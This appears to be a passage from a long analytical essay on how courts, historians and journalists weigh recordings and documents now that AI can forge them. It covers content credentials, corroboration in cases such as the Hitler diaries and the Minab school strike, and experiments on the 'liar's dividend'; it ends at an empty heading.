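As credentials become more common, a picture without one looks more suspicious. Suppose nine in ten pictures of a certain kind are genuine and no fake has a valid credential. If 5% of the genuine pictures have a credential, a picture without one is still about 90% likely to be genuine. If 90% of them have one, that probability falls to 47%. People whose phones are too old to add credentials then become much harder to believe, even though they have done nothing different.

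C2PA and its supporters have not settled how readers should treat media without credentials. Asked whether people should distrust such media, C2PA answers "Maybe," and adds that it does not intend to create a two-tier system. IPTC hopes that missing metadata will one day be enough to indicate that content may be untrustworthy. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, has warned since 2025 that a significant portion of online content will never have traceable provenance. The victim's video in *Amyda* had none, and almost no recordings made before this decade have any. A court or newsroom would be safer treating a valid credential as a point in a file's favour and giving little weight to a missing one, unless the file supposedly came from a source that always signs.

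### Witnesses in danger

A signature that helps a court trace a recording can also help a government find the person who made it. WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026) describes the launch of a report that sets out seven ways this could happen. The scenarios are hypothetical but follow from how the technology works. In one, quoted in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, a filmmaker enters her name while setting up editing software, which by default attaches her account details to every file she exports. When she later sends footage of a labour dispute anonymously to a press freedom organisation, the file includes her name.

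Removing the signer's name may not be enough to hide their identity. In another scenario, a human rights organisation signs its public videos with an unusual program, then publishes anonymous footage from a war zone that carries the same program's signature. A government compares the two, considers who has staff in the region and identifies the organisation. People who check a file may also be exposed, because some checking tools contact an outside server, which can log who checked which file and from where.

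Paquin (2026) explains in *Privacy for C2PA signers* that this is hard to fix because each C2PA certificate is unique, so the authority that issued it can always recognise it. Google's Pixel 10 uses a new certificate for every picture, which stops strangers from linking two pictures to one phone, but the issuer can still trace each certificate. Paquin, who co-wrote the Microsoft study, has built a prototype that can prove a certificate from a trusted authority signed the file without showing which certificate. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. Current checking tools would need to be modified to read the result.

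Paquin's prototype suggests that a witness can stay anonymous while showing that some approved camera made a recording. If so, Paul Reinitz, a consultant quoted by IPTC, goes too far when he says that complete anonymity and verified authenticity cannot go together. A witness who wants to prove that she personally was there will still have to tell someone who she is.

For now, IPTC recommends that publishers delete all existing metadata and sign the file in their own name. This protects the source, but readers lose the camera's evidence and have to trust the publisher, much as they would trust an archive. A newsroom could keep the signed original in case a judge needs it, though a court or a hostile government might then force the newsroom to hand it over.

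### Who runs the trust lists

Software that checks signatures accepts them because somebody has approved the authorities behind them. WITNESS's *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* describes the coalition as made up mainly of technology and news media companies. To join its programme for approved products, a toolmaker must sign a legal agreement and provide evidence that it meets the requirements. Yet Golaszewski and colleagues found that approval depends largely on what companies report about themselves, and that nobody examines their source code. The process may therefore admit large companies that are careless, and keep out small developers even when they are careful.

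The coalition can also change how software treats old files. On January 1, 2026, it was due to freeze an interim trust list. Signatures made while their certificates were valid still count under the old system, but C2PA encourages software makers to distinguish them from those made under the official list. A photograph signed in 2024 may now appear in a separate category, although the file itself has not changed.

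Governments could also take control by passing a law that requires journalists to register with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials. WITNESS points out that this would need no change to the C2PA standard. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* reviews existing methods for connecting government identity systems to the standard.

Supporters can fairly reply that the specifications and the trust list are public, and that other bodies can run their own lists, as IPTC does for publishers. Courts and historians do not have to follow any of these lists. If a dissident signs her videos with a key she made herself, C2PA's list will not cover her key, but a judge could still accept the signature if she published the matching public key years earlier and witnesses confirm that it was hers.

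## The view that corroboration matters more than any single record

Even a signature like the dissident's depends on evidence outside the file. Historians and investigative journalists put that outside evidence first. They treat a fact as established when several independent sources agree on it. A forged or mistaken record then does less harm, because they check it against everything else that survives. The method also works for unsigned records that never reached an archive.

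### How historians test a source

The Donation of Constantine was supposedly a fourth-century decree in which the emperor Constantine gave the pope power over the western Roman Empire. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla argued that someone had written it centuries later. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, he noticed that it mentions satraps, officials that Constantine's government did not have, and a dispute over images in worship that arose only in the eighth century. The Latin was wrong for the period, and historical records did not mention the document.

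Some of Valla's other arguments were weaker. He pointed out that manuscripts of a standard collection of church law included the text only among later additions. *The Donation of Constantine*, an online guide to his treatise, argues that this shows when the text entered the collection, not that it is false.

Source critics also ask who gained from a document. The popes gained from the Donation of Constantine, but Valla had an interest in discrediting it, because he worked for King Alfonso of Aragon, who was fighting the pope over Naples. Reginald Pecock, an English bishop with no such employer, exposed the forgery at around the same time, which supports Valla's conclusion. The two men wrote independently, according to *Reginald Pecock and Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* (2019).

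The West German magazine *Stern* announced in April 1983 that it had found sixty volumes of Hitler's diaries. German police, an American expert and a Swiss expert had all concluded that sample pages seemed to be in Hitler's handwriting. But the forger, Konrad Kujau, had also written some of the specimens they used for comparison, according to DW's *How a German magazine fell for fake Hitler diaries*. Their agreement was worth little because they were partly comparing Kujau's handwriting with his own.

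In *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries*, Henke describes how he and a colleague at the German Federal Archives examined several volumes separately so that neither would influence the other. The diarist had written for more than twelve years without correcting a word, and knew nothing about politics that the newspapers had not printed. He gave a minister a title that came into official use only months later. Laboratory tests showed that the paper, binding and ink dated from after the early 1940s. *Stern* had offered two million marks for the notebooks, and Henke blames reporters and businessmen there for shutting out the magazine's own historians.

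The most useful clue was that the diaries shared mistakes with their sources. Kujau had copied from a post-war book by Max Domarus, who had relied heavily on the Nazi party newspaper, and the diaries repeated many errors from both. When sources share a mistake, one has probably copied another, whereas independent sources can agree on a true statement because it is true. Kujau also added mistakes of his own. Hitler had sent a general a telegram to mark the general's fifty years since joining the army, but Kujau wrote that the general had congratulated Hitler, who was born two years after the general enlisted.

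Generative AI weakens some of these tests more than others. Anachronisms give away forgers who work long after the supposed date, so someone who fakes 2026 minutes in 2026 will make few of them. AI weakens the content test less, because a forger can include only what he knows or guesses. If a document contains an unpublished detail that an unconnected record later confirms, it is unlikely to be a forgery unless the forger was an insider.

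### Checking the videos from Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Iranian officials blamed the United States and Israel, while President Trump blamed Iran. Several newsrooms and research groups used videos, satellite pictures and witness accounts to try to find out what had happened.

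Investigators usually begin by looking for the earliest copy of a video. For New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026), the reporter took screenshots from several points in a video of the damaged school and ran them through three image search engines, which found no copy from before the day of the strike. This check catches old footage with a new caption, a very common kind of fake. It does little to expose a newly generated video, which has no earlier copy. *Lessons from and for Syria* (Bienfait, 2025) mentions a video that supposedly showed underground cells in Syria's Saydnaya prison but turned out to be AI-generated.

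The next step is to identify the uploader. A screenshot soon circulated in which Iran's Revolutionary Guards seemed to confess to hitting the school by mistake. People said it came from official channels, but another journalist traced it to a Telegram account that supports restoring the monarchy. NPR's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026) reported that a later video of a missile hitting a building in the same compound came from Mehr News, an Iranian state agency. Mehr had an interest in blaming the United States, so investigators needed to check the footage against material that Iran did not control.

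To find the location, the New Lines reporter started from a tip that the school stood on a particular boulevard beside a naval base, then compared trees and the building's outline with satellite images. The magazine says that three people independently reached the same coordinates, but they were not entirely independent, because the reporter had seen somebody else's match on Telegram before confirming the spot. This matters less than it would with witnesses, since any reader can repeat the comparison. The same method debunked a picture that supposedly showed an Iranian rocket misfiring near the school. The picture had snowy mountains in the background and came from a town about 800 miles away.

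Once investigators know the place and date, they can estimate the time from shadows, because the sun's direction there is predictable for every minute of the day. They can also compare the sky with weather reports. *Two Waves of Bombing*, by Bellingcat, an investigative group that specialises in public sources, used shadows to date one video to between 10:30 and 11:30 in the morning. Another video, of the smouldering school, was filmed at about the same time. This fits the account of an injured teacher, who put the first explosion at around 11:16. But a video from earlier in March, apparently the Mehr footage, was filmed between 13:30 and 14:30.

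That result complicated the first reports. *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls' school* (Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero, 2026) reports that Bellingcat had identified the missile in the Mehr video as a Tomahawk, which only the United States has among the countries fighting in the war, and that Bellingcat's head of research thought the school had probably been hit in the same attack. If there were two waves, the video is good evidence of what the United States fired at the compound that afternoon but weaker evidence of what struck the school that morning.

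Other evidence supplied some of the missing information. The *New York Times* found from satellite images that the school building belonged to the naval base in 2013 and that a partition separated the two by 2016, which would explain how someone could have targeted the school by mistake. It also examined pictures of missile fragments near the school that bore a US Defense Department code, although the pictures came from Iran's state broadcaster.

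Bellingcat, the *Times*, the Associated Press and CNN all concluded that the United States was probably responsible, but several of their reports rely on the same Mehr video, so they don't count as four independent sources. Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero's list of sources shows that the *Times* and CNN published their first analyses on March 5 and 6, before the reports on that video, so those analyses count separately from it. A later American statement that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the base also counts separately, and it carries extra weight because the United States had no wish to incriminate itself.

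Witnesses and relatives supplied most of what is known about the victims. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths, adds a name from a government official to its minimum count only if an independent source also reports the death. When a local prosecutor announced 156 dead, Airwars found such sources for 152 of them. Many of the relatives' accounts appeared in Iranian media, some of it state-run, so they were not fully independent of the government. Others appeared in foreign magazines. The accounts differed on whether two or three missiles had struck. Small disagreements like this are normal among witnesses to the same event, and perfectly matching accounts would have been more suspicious.

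### Turning this work into evidence for a court

A journalist can publish once she and her editor are convinced, but a court has to be able to examine how she reached her conclusion. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), from OHCHR and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center, gives investigators of war crimes and human rights abuses a common procedure. They search online, make a preliminary assessment of what they find, then collect, preserve, verify and analyse it. The protocol sets principles and does not prescribe particular software, which will change. An investigator saves a post with its address and time of capture, computes a hash, and logs her searches. The defence can then examine the saved copy even if the uploader deletes the post, and can use the log to ask what she failed to look for.

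*Putting Principles into Practice* (Minogue, Allen and colleagues) describes a 2021 test of such methods. The Global Legal Action Network (GLAN), a group of lawyers, and Bellingcat staged a mock hearing before Joanna Korner, then an English criminal judge and now a judge at the International Criminal Court (ICC). Real barristers argued over a real video of a 2018 airstrike in Sana'a, Yemen. The fictional defendant, a Saudi pilot, admitted the attack but said he had carried it out at 7 a.m., when no civilians were present.

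The video shows people trying to free someone from rubble before a second explosion. Nobody knew who had filmed or uploaded it. Twitter had stripped its metadata, and somebody had joined two clips together. An expert followed the Berkeley Protocol and used landmarks and shadows to establish the place and time. Korner acknowledged the video's defects but ruled that other evidence made up for them. That evidence included the expert's findings, other posts about the attack, a doctor's account of the casualties and the pilot's admission. She excluded the words spoken in the video as unfairly prejudicial.

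One of her reasons was that the video had appeared online within hours of the strike, which she thought left too little time for a sophisticated fake. That reason is weaker now that anyone can generate a convincing clip in minutes. The hearing was easier than a real trial would be, because the doctor was fictional, the lawyers spent little time on the chain of custody, and both sides accepted that the airstrike had happened.

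*Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, by Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht, describes a later study in which mock jurors watched a recorded trial about a Yemen airstrike video. They generally trusted the expert and accepted the video as authentic. They worried less about deepfakes than about the absence of the person who had filmed it.

The ICC took a similar approach in July 2025, when it convicted Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona of crimes in the Central African Republic. The case included about 943 items from Facebook. Irving and Rewald (2025) explain in *Digital Evidence Before the ICC* that the judges gave such material little weight unless someone who took part in the exchange or otherwise knew about it gave evidence. The judges presumed that phone companies' call records were reliable, but the records alone could not show who had been holding the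 phone. The judges also refused to presume that Facebook material was false just because people post false things there.

The ICC's rules do not formally require corroboration, and there is good reason to leave them that way. *New evidence, new challenges* (McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen, 2026) reports interviews with 12 current and former ICC judges. One called it "dangerous" to rely on a single piece of phone footage as direct evidence. Another, comparing Ukraine with Sudan, pointed out that people in poor countries without electricity or smartphones will produce far less footage. Torture in detention and sexual violence are also rarely recorded by more than one camera. The victim in *Amyda* had one video and her own testimony, so she could not have met a strict requirement for multiple recordings.

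### When five reports count as one

Suppose five local news sites report that a planning committee approved an application. Before reading them, a historian thinks approval and deferral are equally likely. Each reporter who watches a meeting gets the result right nine times in ten, and the council's AI summary is just as accurate.

With one report, the odds that the committee approved the application are 9 to 1. Each further report that agrees multiplies the odds by nine, but only if it could be wrong independently of the others. If reporters faithfully rewrite the same AI summary without watching the meeting, their reports will all be right or all be wrong, so they count as one.

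| What the five reporters did | Odds that the committee approved | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All five watched the meeting separately | 59,049 to 1 | 99.998% |
| One watched, four rewrote the AI summary | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| All five rewrote the AI summary | 9 to 1 | 90% |

A single reporter who watched the meeting therefore provides as much evidence as all the rewrites put together. Real cases are seldom this simple. If the five reporters watched the same video and the chair's microphone cut out during the vote, they could all make the same mistake without copying anyone. Five different AI tools would probably also have trouble with the same muffled word, so their agreement is stronger evidence than one summary but weaker than five independent ones.

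Copying used to be easier to spot because copyists tended to keep the original's phrases. An AI system can rewrite a summary in five different styles, but it will usually keep the facts, so a misspelt name or an impossible vote count may still expose the common source, as Domarus's errors did in the diaries. If the summary's only mistake was the outcome of the vote, nothing in the five articles would reveal it. A reader would have to depend on the reporters having disclosed their source.

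### What newsrooms leave for later readers

This makes newsroom standards important to people who will search news archives decades from now. The Associated Press's 2023 guidelines tell its journalists to treat AI output as unvetted source material, so they need to confirm it elsewhere before using it. They may not use generative AI to add or remove anything in a news photograph. An AI-generated picture can run if it is the subject of a story and the caption labels it as AI-generated. As long as the caption stays attached, a historian who finds the picture in 2060 will know not to use it as evidence of an event.

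Newsroom standards vary and can fail when the text comes from outside. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* both carried a syndicated summer reading list that a freelancer had compiled with AI. Ten of its 15 books did not exist, including a novel, *Tidewater Dreams*, that the list attributed to Isabel Allende. A future biographer could find the title in two respectable newspapers and not think to check a publisher's catalogue, which would reveal the error.

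The Associated Press requires its staff to label corrections as corrections rather than updates, but on live web stories it replaces the old version with the corrected one. This is best for readers that day. However, a historian needs the old version to find out what people believed that morning, or which other outlets copied the error before the agency fixed it.

Partial updates can also cause confusion. Airwars' page on Minab, last updated on October 8, 2026, gives a minimum of 157 deaths at the top and 152 further down, probably because someone revised the summary but not the older passage. Each figure may have been right given the evidence Airwars had at the time, but a reader needs a dated history of changes to see that. Courts may need one too. The law professor Alexa Koenig told Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero that war crimes cases can take decades to build, and that early reporting can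 later give investigators critical clues.

### A forger who supplies the corroboration

A forger can now use AI to produce many records that agree with each other. Suppose a rival accuses the chair of a planning committee of taking a bribe, and produces a year of emails, three invoices, a calendar and a photograph of a handshake. A forger without AI would have struggled to keep all the names, dates and amounts consistent, but an AI system can do it in an afternoon. The files all come from the rival's laptop, so they count as one source however well they match.

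An investigator would look for records that other people hold and the rival cannot easily change, such as the developer's bank statements, the phone company's logs and the other side's copies of the emails. If the invoices give payment dates on which no money left the developer's account, the whole set becomes doubtful, because the same person supplied it. The check is weaker if the alleged bribe was paid in cash.

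The satellite images and sun calculators that investigators use are public, so a careful forger could use them to generate a video with the right trees and shadows. Matching a location therefore catches footage from the wrong place more reliably than it catches a deliberate, well-researched fake. But a forger cannot control the footage that strangers shot at the same moment and may publish later. Records made for another purpose before the dispute began are especially valuable for the same reason. For example, the 2013 satellite image of the Minab naval base existed long before anyone had a motive to lie about the school.

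Corroboration takes a lot of work. Airwars spent months identifying the dead from one strike, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. The unit that GLAN and Bellingcat set up to prepare such material for courts stopped operating in July 2025, although GLAN continues the work. A disputed planning vote in a small town will seldom get that much attention, and often the only sources will be the council's files and any articles a local reporter based on them.

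## The view that records will lose their power to settle disputes

Corroborating a record takes time and money, and most disputes get little of either. Pessimists think records will therefore lose their power to settle disputes, now that anyone can plausibly call a recording fake. They expect people to stop changing their minds when a genuine record contradicts them, even if deepfakes fool few people. Both sides will then argue about tapes that would once have ended the argument.

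### The liar's dividend

The term "liar's dividend" comes from *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019), in which two American law professors survey the harm deepfakes could do. They describe two ways deepfakes help people deny what they have done. One is to make a fake that seems to contradict the accusation, such as a video that places the accused somewhere else. They consider this risky because an expert may expose the fake, but less so when the press is not interested and the other side lacks technical help. The other is to call genuine evidence a deepfake, which takes no skill and almost no resources.

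Chesney and Citron argue that the liar's dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes, because people who know that recordings can be faked are more likely to believe a false denial of a real one. A teacher who shows a class how easily software can fake a politician's voice also gives the students a reason to believe a politician who lies about a genuine tape. Chesney and Citron expect existing distrust of the news and people's habit of accepting whatever suits them to make this worse. They think authoritarian leaders will benefit most, because the most prominent voices tend to win when nobody can establish the facts.

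"Deep Fakes: A Looming Challenge for Privacy, Democracy, and National Security" opens with an example that is more encouraging than its conclusion. In 2018 Emma González, who had survived a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, appeared in a *Teen Vogue* video tearing up a shooting target. Someone altered an image from it so that she seemed to be tearing up the US Constitution. The fake spread widely and many people believed it, but journalists could debunk it quickly because anyone could find the original at its source. The forgery was also poor. A published original would still expose the much better forgery someone could make today, but if a recording exists only on one person's phone, there is no published original to compare with an altered version.

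Chesney and Citron also foresee companies selling alibis. A politician could record her whole life and use the footage to disprove a fabricated scandal. This might work, but she would give up most of her privacy, and so would everyone she met.

### Recordings as a check on what people say

Most of what anyone knows about public events comes from other people's accounts. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, the philosopher Rini (2020) argues that recordings help keep those accounts truthful. Sometimes a recording exposes a particular lie. In 1974 President Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up. He then had to hand over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation. His closest defenders turned on him, and he resigned within weeks.

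Rini thinks recordings have a more important effect when nobody plays them, which she calls passive regulation. People who describe a public event know that someone may have filmed it, so even a dishonest witness has a reason to be careful.

She predicts that a series of "backstop crises" will weaken both effects. In each, a damaging recording appears, its subject says it is fake, experts argue on television for days about a blink or a lip movement, and viewers side with the party they already support. These crises do harm even if nobody believes a fake. The public learns from each one that a reasonable person can doubt a recording, until people who give false accounts no longer worry that a tape will contradict them.

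Rini calls her claims about these consequences "speculative and somewhat vague." The claim about everyday honesty is the hardest to test. She suspects that people have given fewer false accounts since recording became widespread, but she offers no data. The claim about exposing lies has better support, because the Nixon tape changed minds that months of testimony had not.

Even if Rini is right, recordings are a fairly new check on testimony. She dates the first known audio recording to 1857 and the oldest surviving film to 1888. For centuries before that, courts and historians settled disputes using documents and witnesses, and they would have to rely on those again if recordings lost their special standing. They would be somewhat worse off than in 1850, though, because software can now forge documents too.

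### How much a video proves

Another philosopher, Don Fallis, treats the problem as one of degree. People cannot be everywhere, so they need sources they can trust without much checking. In *Seeing is not believing*, Fallis says video is often the next best thing to being there. His paper *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), he says that if fakes become cheap and easy, a video will prove no more than a drawing.

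An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a video seems to show the chair of a planning committee taking cash from a developer. Before watching it, a resident puts the odds that he took a bribe at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. How much the video should change her estimate depends on how much more likely such a video is to exist if he took the bribe than if he didn't.

If a bribe took place, there might be a 10% chance that someone would film it and release the footage. If no bribe took place, the chance that such a video would appear might be only 0.1%, because faking one takes skill and money. The video is therefore 100 times more likely to appear if the bribe happened. If the odds of a bribe were 1 to 4 before the video appeared, multiplying them by 100 gives 25 to 1, or a probability of about 96%.

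Now suppose forgery has become easy and the chair has enemies, so the chance of a video appearing without a bribe rises to 2%. The video is then only five times as likely to appear if the bribe happened as if it didn't, which puts the odds of a bribe at 1.25 to 1, or about 56%. Even if the video is genuine, it has lost most of its power to persuade a careful viewer.

| What the resident has seen | Times likelier if the bribe happened | Odds of a bribe | Probability |
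|---|---|---|---|
| No video | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One video, forgery rare | 100 | 25 to 1 | 96% |
| One video, forgery common | 5 | 1.25 to 1 | 56% |
| Two independent videos, forgery common | 25 | 6.25 to 1 | 86% |
| Three independent videos, forgery common | 125 | 31.25 to 1 | 97% |

A probability of 56% would be just enough for a civil claim but far too low for a criminal conviction. Even so, the weaker video raised the resident's estimate from 20% to 56%. It would be worthless only if it were equally likely to appear whether or not the chair took a bribe. Three independent videos would raise the estimate slightly more than one did when forgery was rare. But a forger can make three almost as easily as one, so the resident would need to know that they came from unconnected people.

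The ratio also varies from one video to another. An anonymous clip released the week before an election might be only slightly more likely to appear if its content is true than if it is false. Footage from the council's camera, which an archive has held ever since, might still have a ratio of 100. We can therefore learn little about well-kept records from a fall in the average.

The same arithmetic applies to the chair's denial. An innocent chair would certainly say the video was fake. If nine in ten guilty chairs would say so too, the denial is 0.9 times as likely from a guilty chair as from an innocent one. It therefore reduces odds of 25 to 1 only to 22.5 to 1, which should hardly change a careful resident's mind. On these numbers, a lying chair gains far more from other people's forgeries, which had already weakened the video as evidence, than from his own denial.

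Some philosophers think Fallis understates the danger. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* argues that a few sophisticated fakes could stop people from gaining knowledge from video even if nearly everything they believed from it stayed true. In the thought experiment behind the title, a traveller sees a real barn in a district full of fake barn fronts. He correctly believes it is a barn, but only by luck, since he could easily have looked at a fake. Likewise, someone who watches a genuine video could easily have watched a deepfake instead. This standard may capture what philosophers mean by knowledge, but it is stricter than the tests that courts and historians apply, which all tolerate some risk of error.

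On the other side, *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares, 2022) uses a model from the study of animal signals to argue that the threat may be negligible, even if deepfakes make false alarms more likely. An animal that ignored every alarm call because some are false would not survive long. Similarly, a newsroom might do better to trust video and correct an occasional mistake than to ignore video altogether. The comparison works less well for a defendant who could go to prison because of one false recording.

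### Trust in the people behind the camera

Rini's argument depends on a difference between recordings and pictures made by hand. A painter can put in whatever he likes, so people who learn something from a painting are relying on his word. Her example is an 1857 painting of a Greek temple in Sicily, which looked wrong to her because she had visited the place. A photograph confirmed that the painter had shown a view that doesn't exist. In her view, a photograph or video can correct what people say because it works more like seeing for oneself. If deepfakes reduce recordings to one more person's word, recordings can no longer provide that correction. The most direct reply to Rini is Habgood-Coote's *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023).

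Habgood-Coote replies that people who trusted recordings were always trusting other people. He borrows an idea about instruments from the philosopher Sandy Goldberg. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on those who designed, made and maintained it, even if she never thinks about them. Viewers of photographs likewise rely on the people who take, edit and publish them to follow certain rules. Habgood-Coote quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who noticed that people still trusted photographs after digital editing had made them easy to manipulate. Lopes explained that where photographs serve as evidence, manipulation is "unprofessional, and is punished."

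On this account, recordings will keep their value as long as people enforce such rules. Habgood-Coote accepts that deceptive deepfakes make video less trustworthy, but he thinks the talk of catastrophe has distracted people from the practical questions of how to produce and share images and what to do about people who cheat. He also questions whether society ever needed one kind of evidence to back up all the others. People may just check accounts against each other, in which case a recording can still be useful as one of them.

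Habgood-Coote's reply is convincing for institutional records, because a news agency can dismiss a photographer who fakes a picture and a council can discipline an officer who edits its audio. It is less convincing for the video in *Amyda*, whose maker answered to no profession. Viewers could trust anonymous footage mainly because it was hard to fake, and that protection has largely gone. Fallis's account therefore fits such footage better than Habgood-Coote's, which is better suited to archives and newsrooms. This loss does not affect written records such as minutes and invoices, which never had the special standing that Rini gives to recordings, because readers have always had to rely on the people who wrote and kept them.

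Rini expected critics to ask why Photoshop had not already caused the crisis she predicts. She answers that moving pictures and sound grip people more than still photographs, so losing faith in them may be more disorienting. She adds that software can quickly produce a second recording when somebody doubts the first. Her second answer is better, because asking for another recording used to be a good test.

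Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, disputes Rini's and Fallis's predictions and argues that deepfake technology is not especially good at producing believable political misinformation. Even if he is right, the liar's dividend would remain. A person who falsely calls a tape fake needs an audience that thinks convincing fakes are possible, whether or not one has ever fooled that audience.

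### Five American experiments

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) were the first to test experimentally whether false denials work. For *The Liar's Dividend*, they ran five online surveys with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made offensive remarks. All five surveys presented the scandals as text, and two also showed some participants the original video.

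In four of the surveys, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw one, written by the researchers, in which the politician falsely claimed misinformation. One version appealed to general uncertainty. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, give its message as "you can't know what's true these days." The other version blamed the politician's opponents and called on supporters to rally behind the politician. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

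The table gives the change in support compared with silence, in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Researchers in this field usually call 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

| How people learned of the scandal | "Nobody can know what is true" | "My opponents are behind this" |
|---|---|---|
| Text, four surveys combined | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
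| Video, November 2022 | No clear effect | +0.14 |

In the first survey, 44% of people who read about a scandal and saw no response from the politician said they would not support the politician. Among those who read a false claim by the politician that the story was misinformation, the share was between 32% and 34%. The claims also reduced opposition among supporters of the other party. The researchers had expected claims that blamed opponents to work best on the politician's own side, and claims that appealed to uncertainty to work best on independents.

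These results support the pessimists' view less than they first seem to. The remaining survey compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The appeal to uncertainty was more effective than the apology by 0.10 standard deviations but more effective than the plain denial by only 0.06, and the second difference could easily have been due to chance. Schiff and colleagues accept that the liar's dividend may be no larger today than it has always been. They add that talk of fake news might have made plain denials more effective too, which their design could not test.

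Support for a politician is also different from belief in a record. A voter may like someone who fights back while accepting that the story is true. The early surveys found no clear effect on belief. In the last survey, the researchers asked more precisely whether the politician had "really said" the words. Of the people who saw no response, 44% believed the politician had, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw a false claim. The drop is real, but it comes from one survey of people who had only read about the remarks.

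In one survey, the appeal to uncertainty alone raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, and adding a fact-check that rejected the claim removed almost all of that gain. This is only modest evidence that fact-checking works, because the initial gain was small and its statistical support was borderline. The false claims did not reduce people's general trust in the media in any of the four surveys that compared them with silence.

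Between the two surveys that used video, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, and only the later survey found a clear gain from denying a video. Greater awareness may explain this, as Chesney and Citron would predict. But the later survey also took place just after the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling was high, and used a different pool of participants. Both surveys were finished before convincing AI video was widely available, so they are weak evidence of how people would react to the same denials today.

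### A German experiment with video

In a smaller experiment at the start of 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel of the University of Würzburg found a clear effect for video. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, they showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of an American state politician, either Dade Phelan of Texas or Robin Comey of Connecticut, slurring words and pausing during a speech. They asked participants to imagine finding the video on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Half then read a statement in which the politician called the video a deepfake, and the other half read an apology.

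The researchers had written both statements. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, Phelan scored 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology. Comey scored 4.07 and 3.01. The difference is roughly one standard deviation, several times larger than any difference in the American surveys.

Much of the gap probably arises because Grohmann and colleagues compared the deepfake claim with an apology and did not include a group that saw no response. Apologizing for being drunk at work confirms the accusation, which hurts the politician's reputation as a leader. The score after the deepfake claim may look high mainly because the apology did so much damage. The researchers' own analysis fits this reading, since the deepfake claim raised leadership scores by 1.22 points compared with the apology, but only about 0.20 of that was linked to a stronger belief that the video was fake.

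The comparison with an apology cannot be the whole explanation, because Schiff and colleagues made the same comparison with text and found a difference of only 0.10 standard deviations. The kind of scandal may matter too. The German participants were rating competence, which drunkenness directly affects, whereas a politician can apologise for an offensive remark and still seem capable. The Würzburg team also points out that half of the American videos were somewhat familiar to viewers, who may therefore have trusted them more, while the German participants did not know the politicians or the incidents. The German participants also watched in English, so some may have found it harder to judge whether a speaker was slurring.

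Participants' ratings of the videos themselves are more worrying. They judged whether the footage was technically manipulated on a scale from 1 (it was not) to 7 (it was), with 4 meaning undecided. Those who read Phelan's deepfake claim gave an average of 5.21. Those who read his apology gave 4.09, so on average they were undecided about a genuine video even after its subject had apparently admitted it was real. The corresponding averages for Comey were 4.12 and 3.32. The researchers defined deepfakes for everyone just before asking this question, which probably made people more suspicious than they would be in ordinary life.

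The participants were not typical voters, since their average age was about 30, most were students, and none could vote for either politician. Like the Americans, they saw a single claim and answered straight away. Neither team measured the effect of hearing such claims for years, so the experiments don't test Rini's argument, which is about a slow loss of trust. Repetition could reduce people's trust, but Grohmann and colleagues point out that it could also teach people to ignore politicians who call everything fake.

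### Denials in politics

Politicians were calling genuine evidence fake before most people had heard of deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues give two examples from 2017. Alfonso Dastis, then Spain's foreign minister, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by talking about fake photos. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his offensive remarks "phony, engineered tapes," although experts had confirmed they were genuine.

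Such denials can also fail. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter who had recorded him on her phone. According to Rini, he conceded that the voice might sound like his but said he could not tell, because he only heard his own voice through his body. The public did not believe him, and he soon had to resign. An official today could offer a better excuse, but the reporter could still describe what happened and say when she recorded it.

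Gabon had a more dangerous dispute later that year. President Ali Bongo had suffered a stroke and had not appeared in public for months. When a video of him came out, some opponents said software had generated it, and some thought he was dead. The accusation contributed to a failed coup attempt. Bongo later reappeared, and the video now seems unlikely to have been a deepfake. In March 2026, people also disputed the authenticity of a video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

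The Gabonese case differs from the usual picture of the liar's dividend because the people who doubted the video may have been sincere. It shows that suspicion can do harm even when nobody is lying. Some of these disputes end because a living president can appear before a room full of witnesses, which is much better evidence than another video, but that can't settle a dispute about a president who has died.

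Famous cases are a poor guide to how often false denials succeed. If a newspaper receives a genuine tape but decides not to publish it because the subject calls it a deepfake, the public may never find out. Chesney and Citron predicted this kind of caution, and the liar's dividend may be largest in such cases.

### Denials in court

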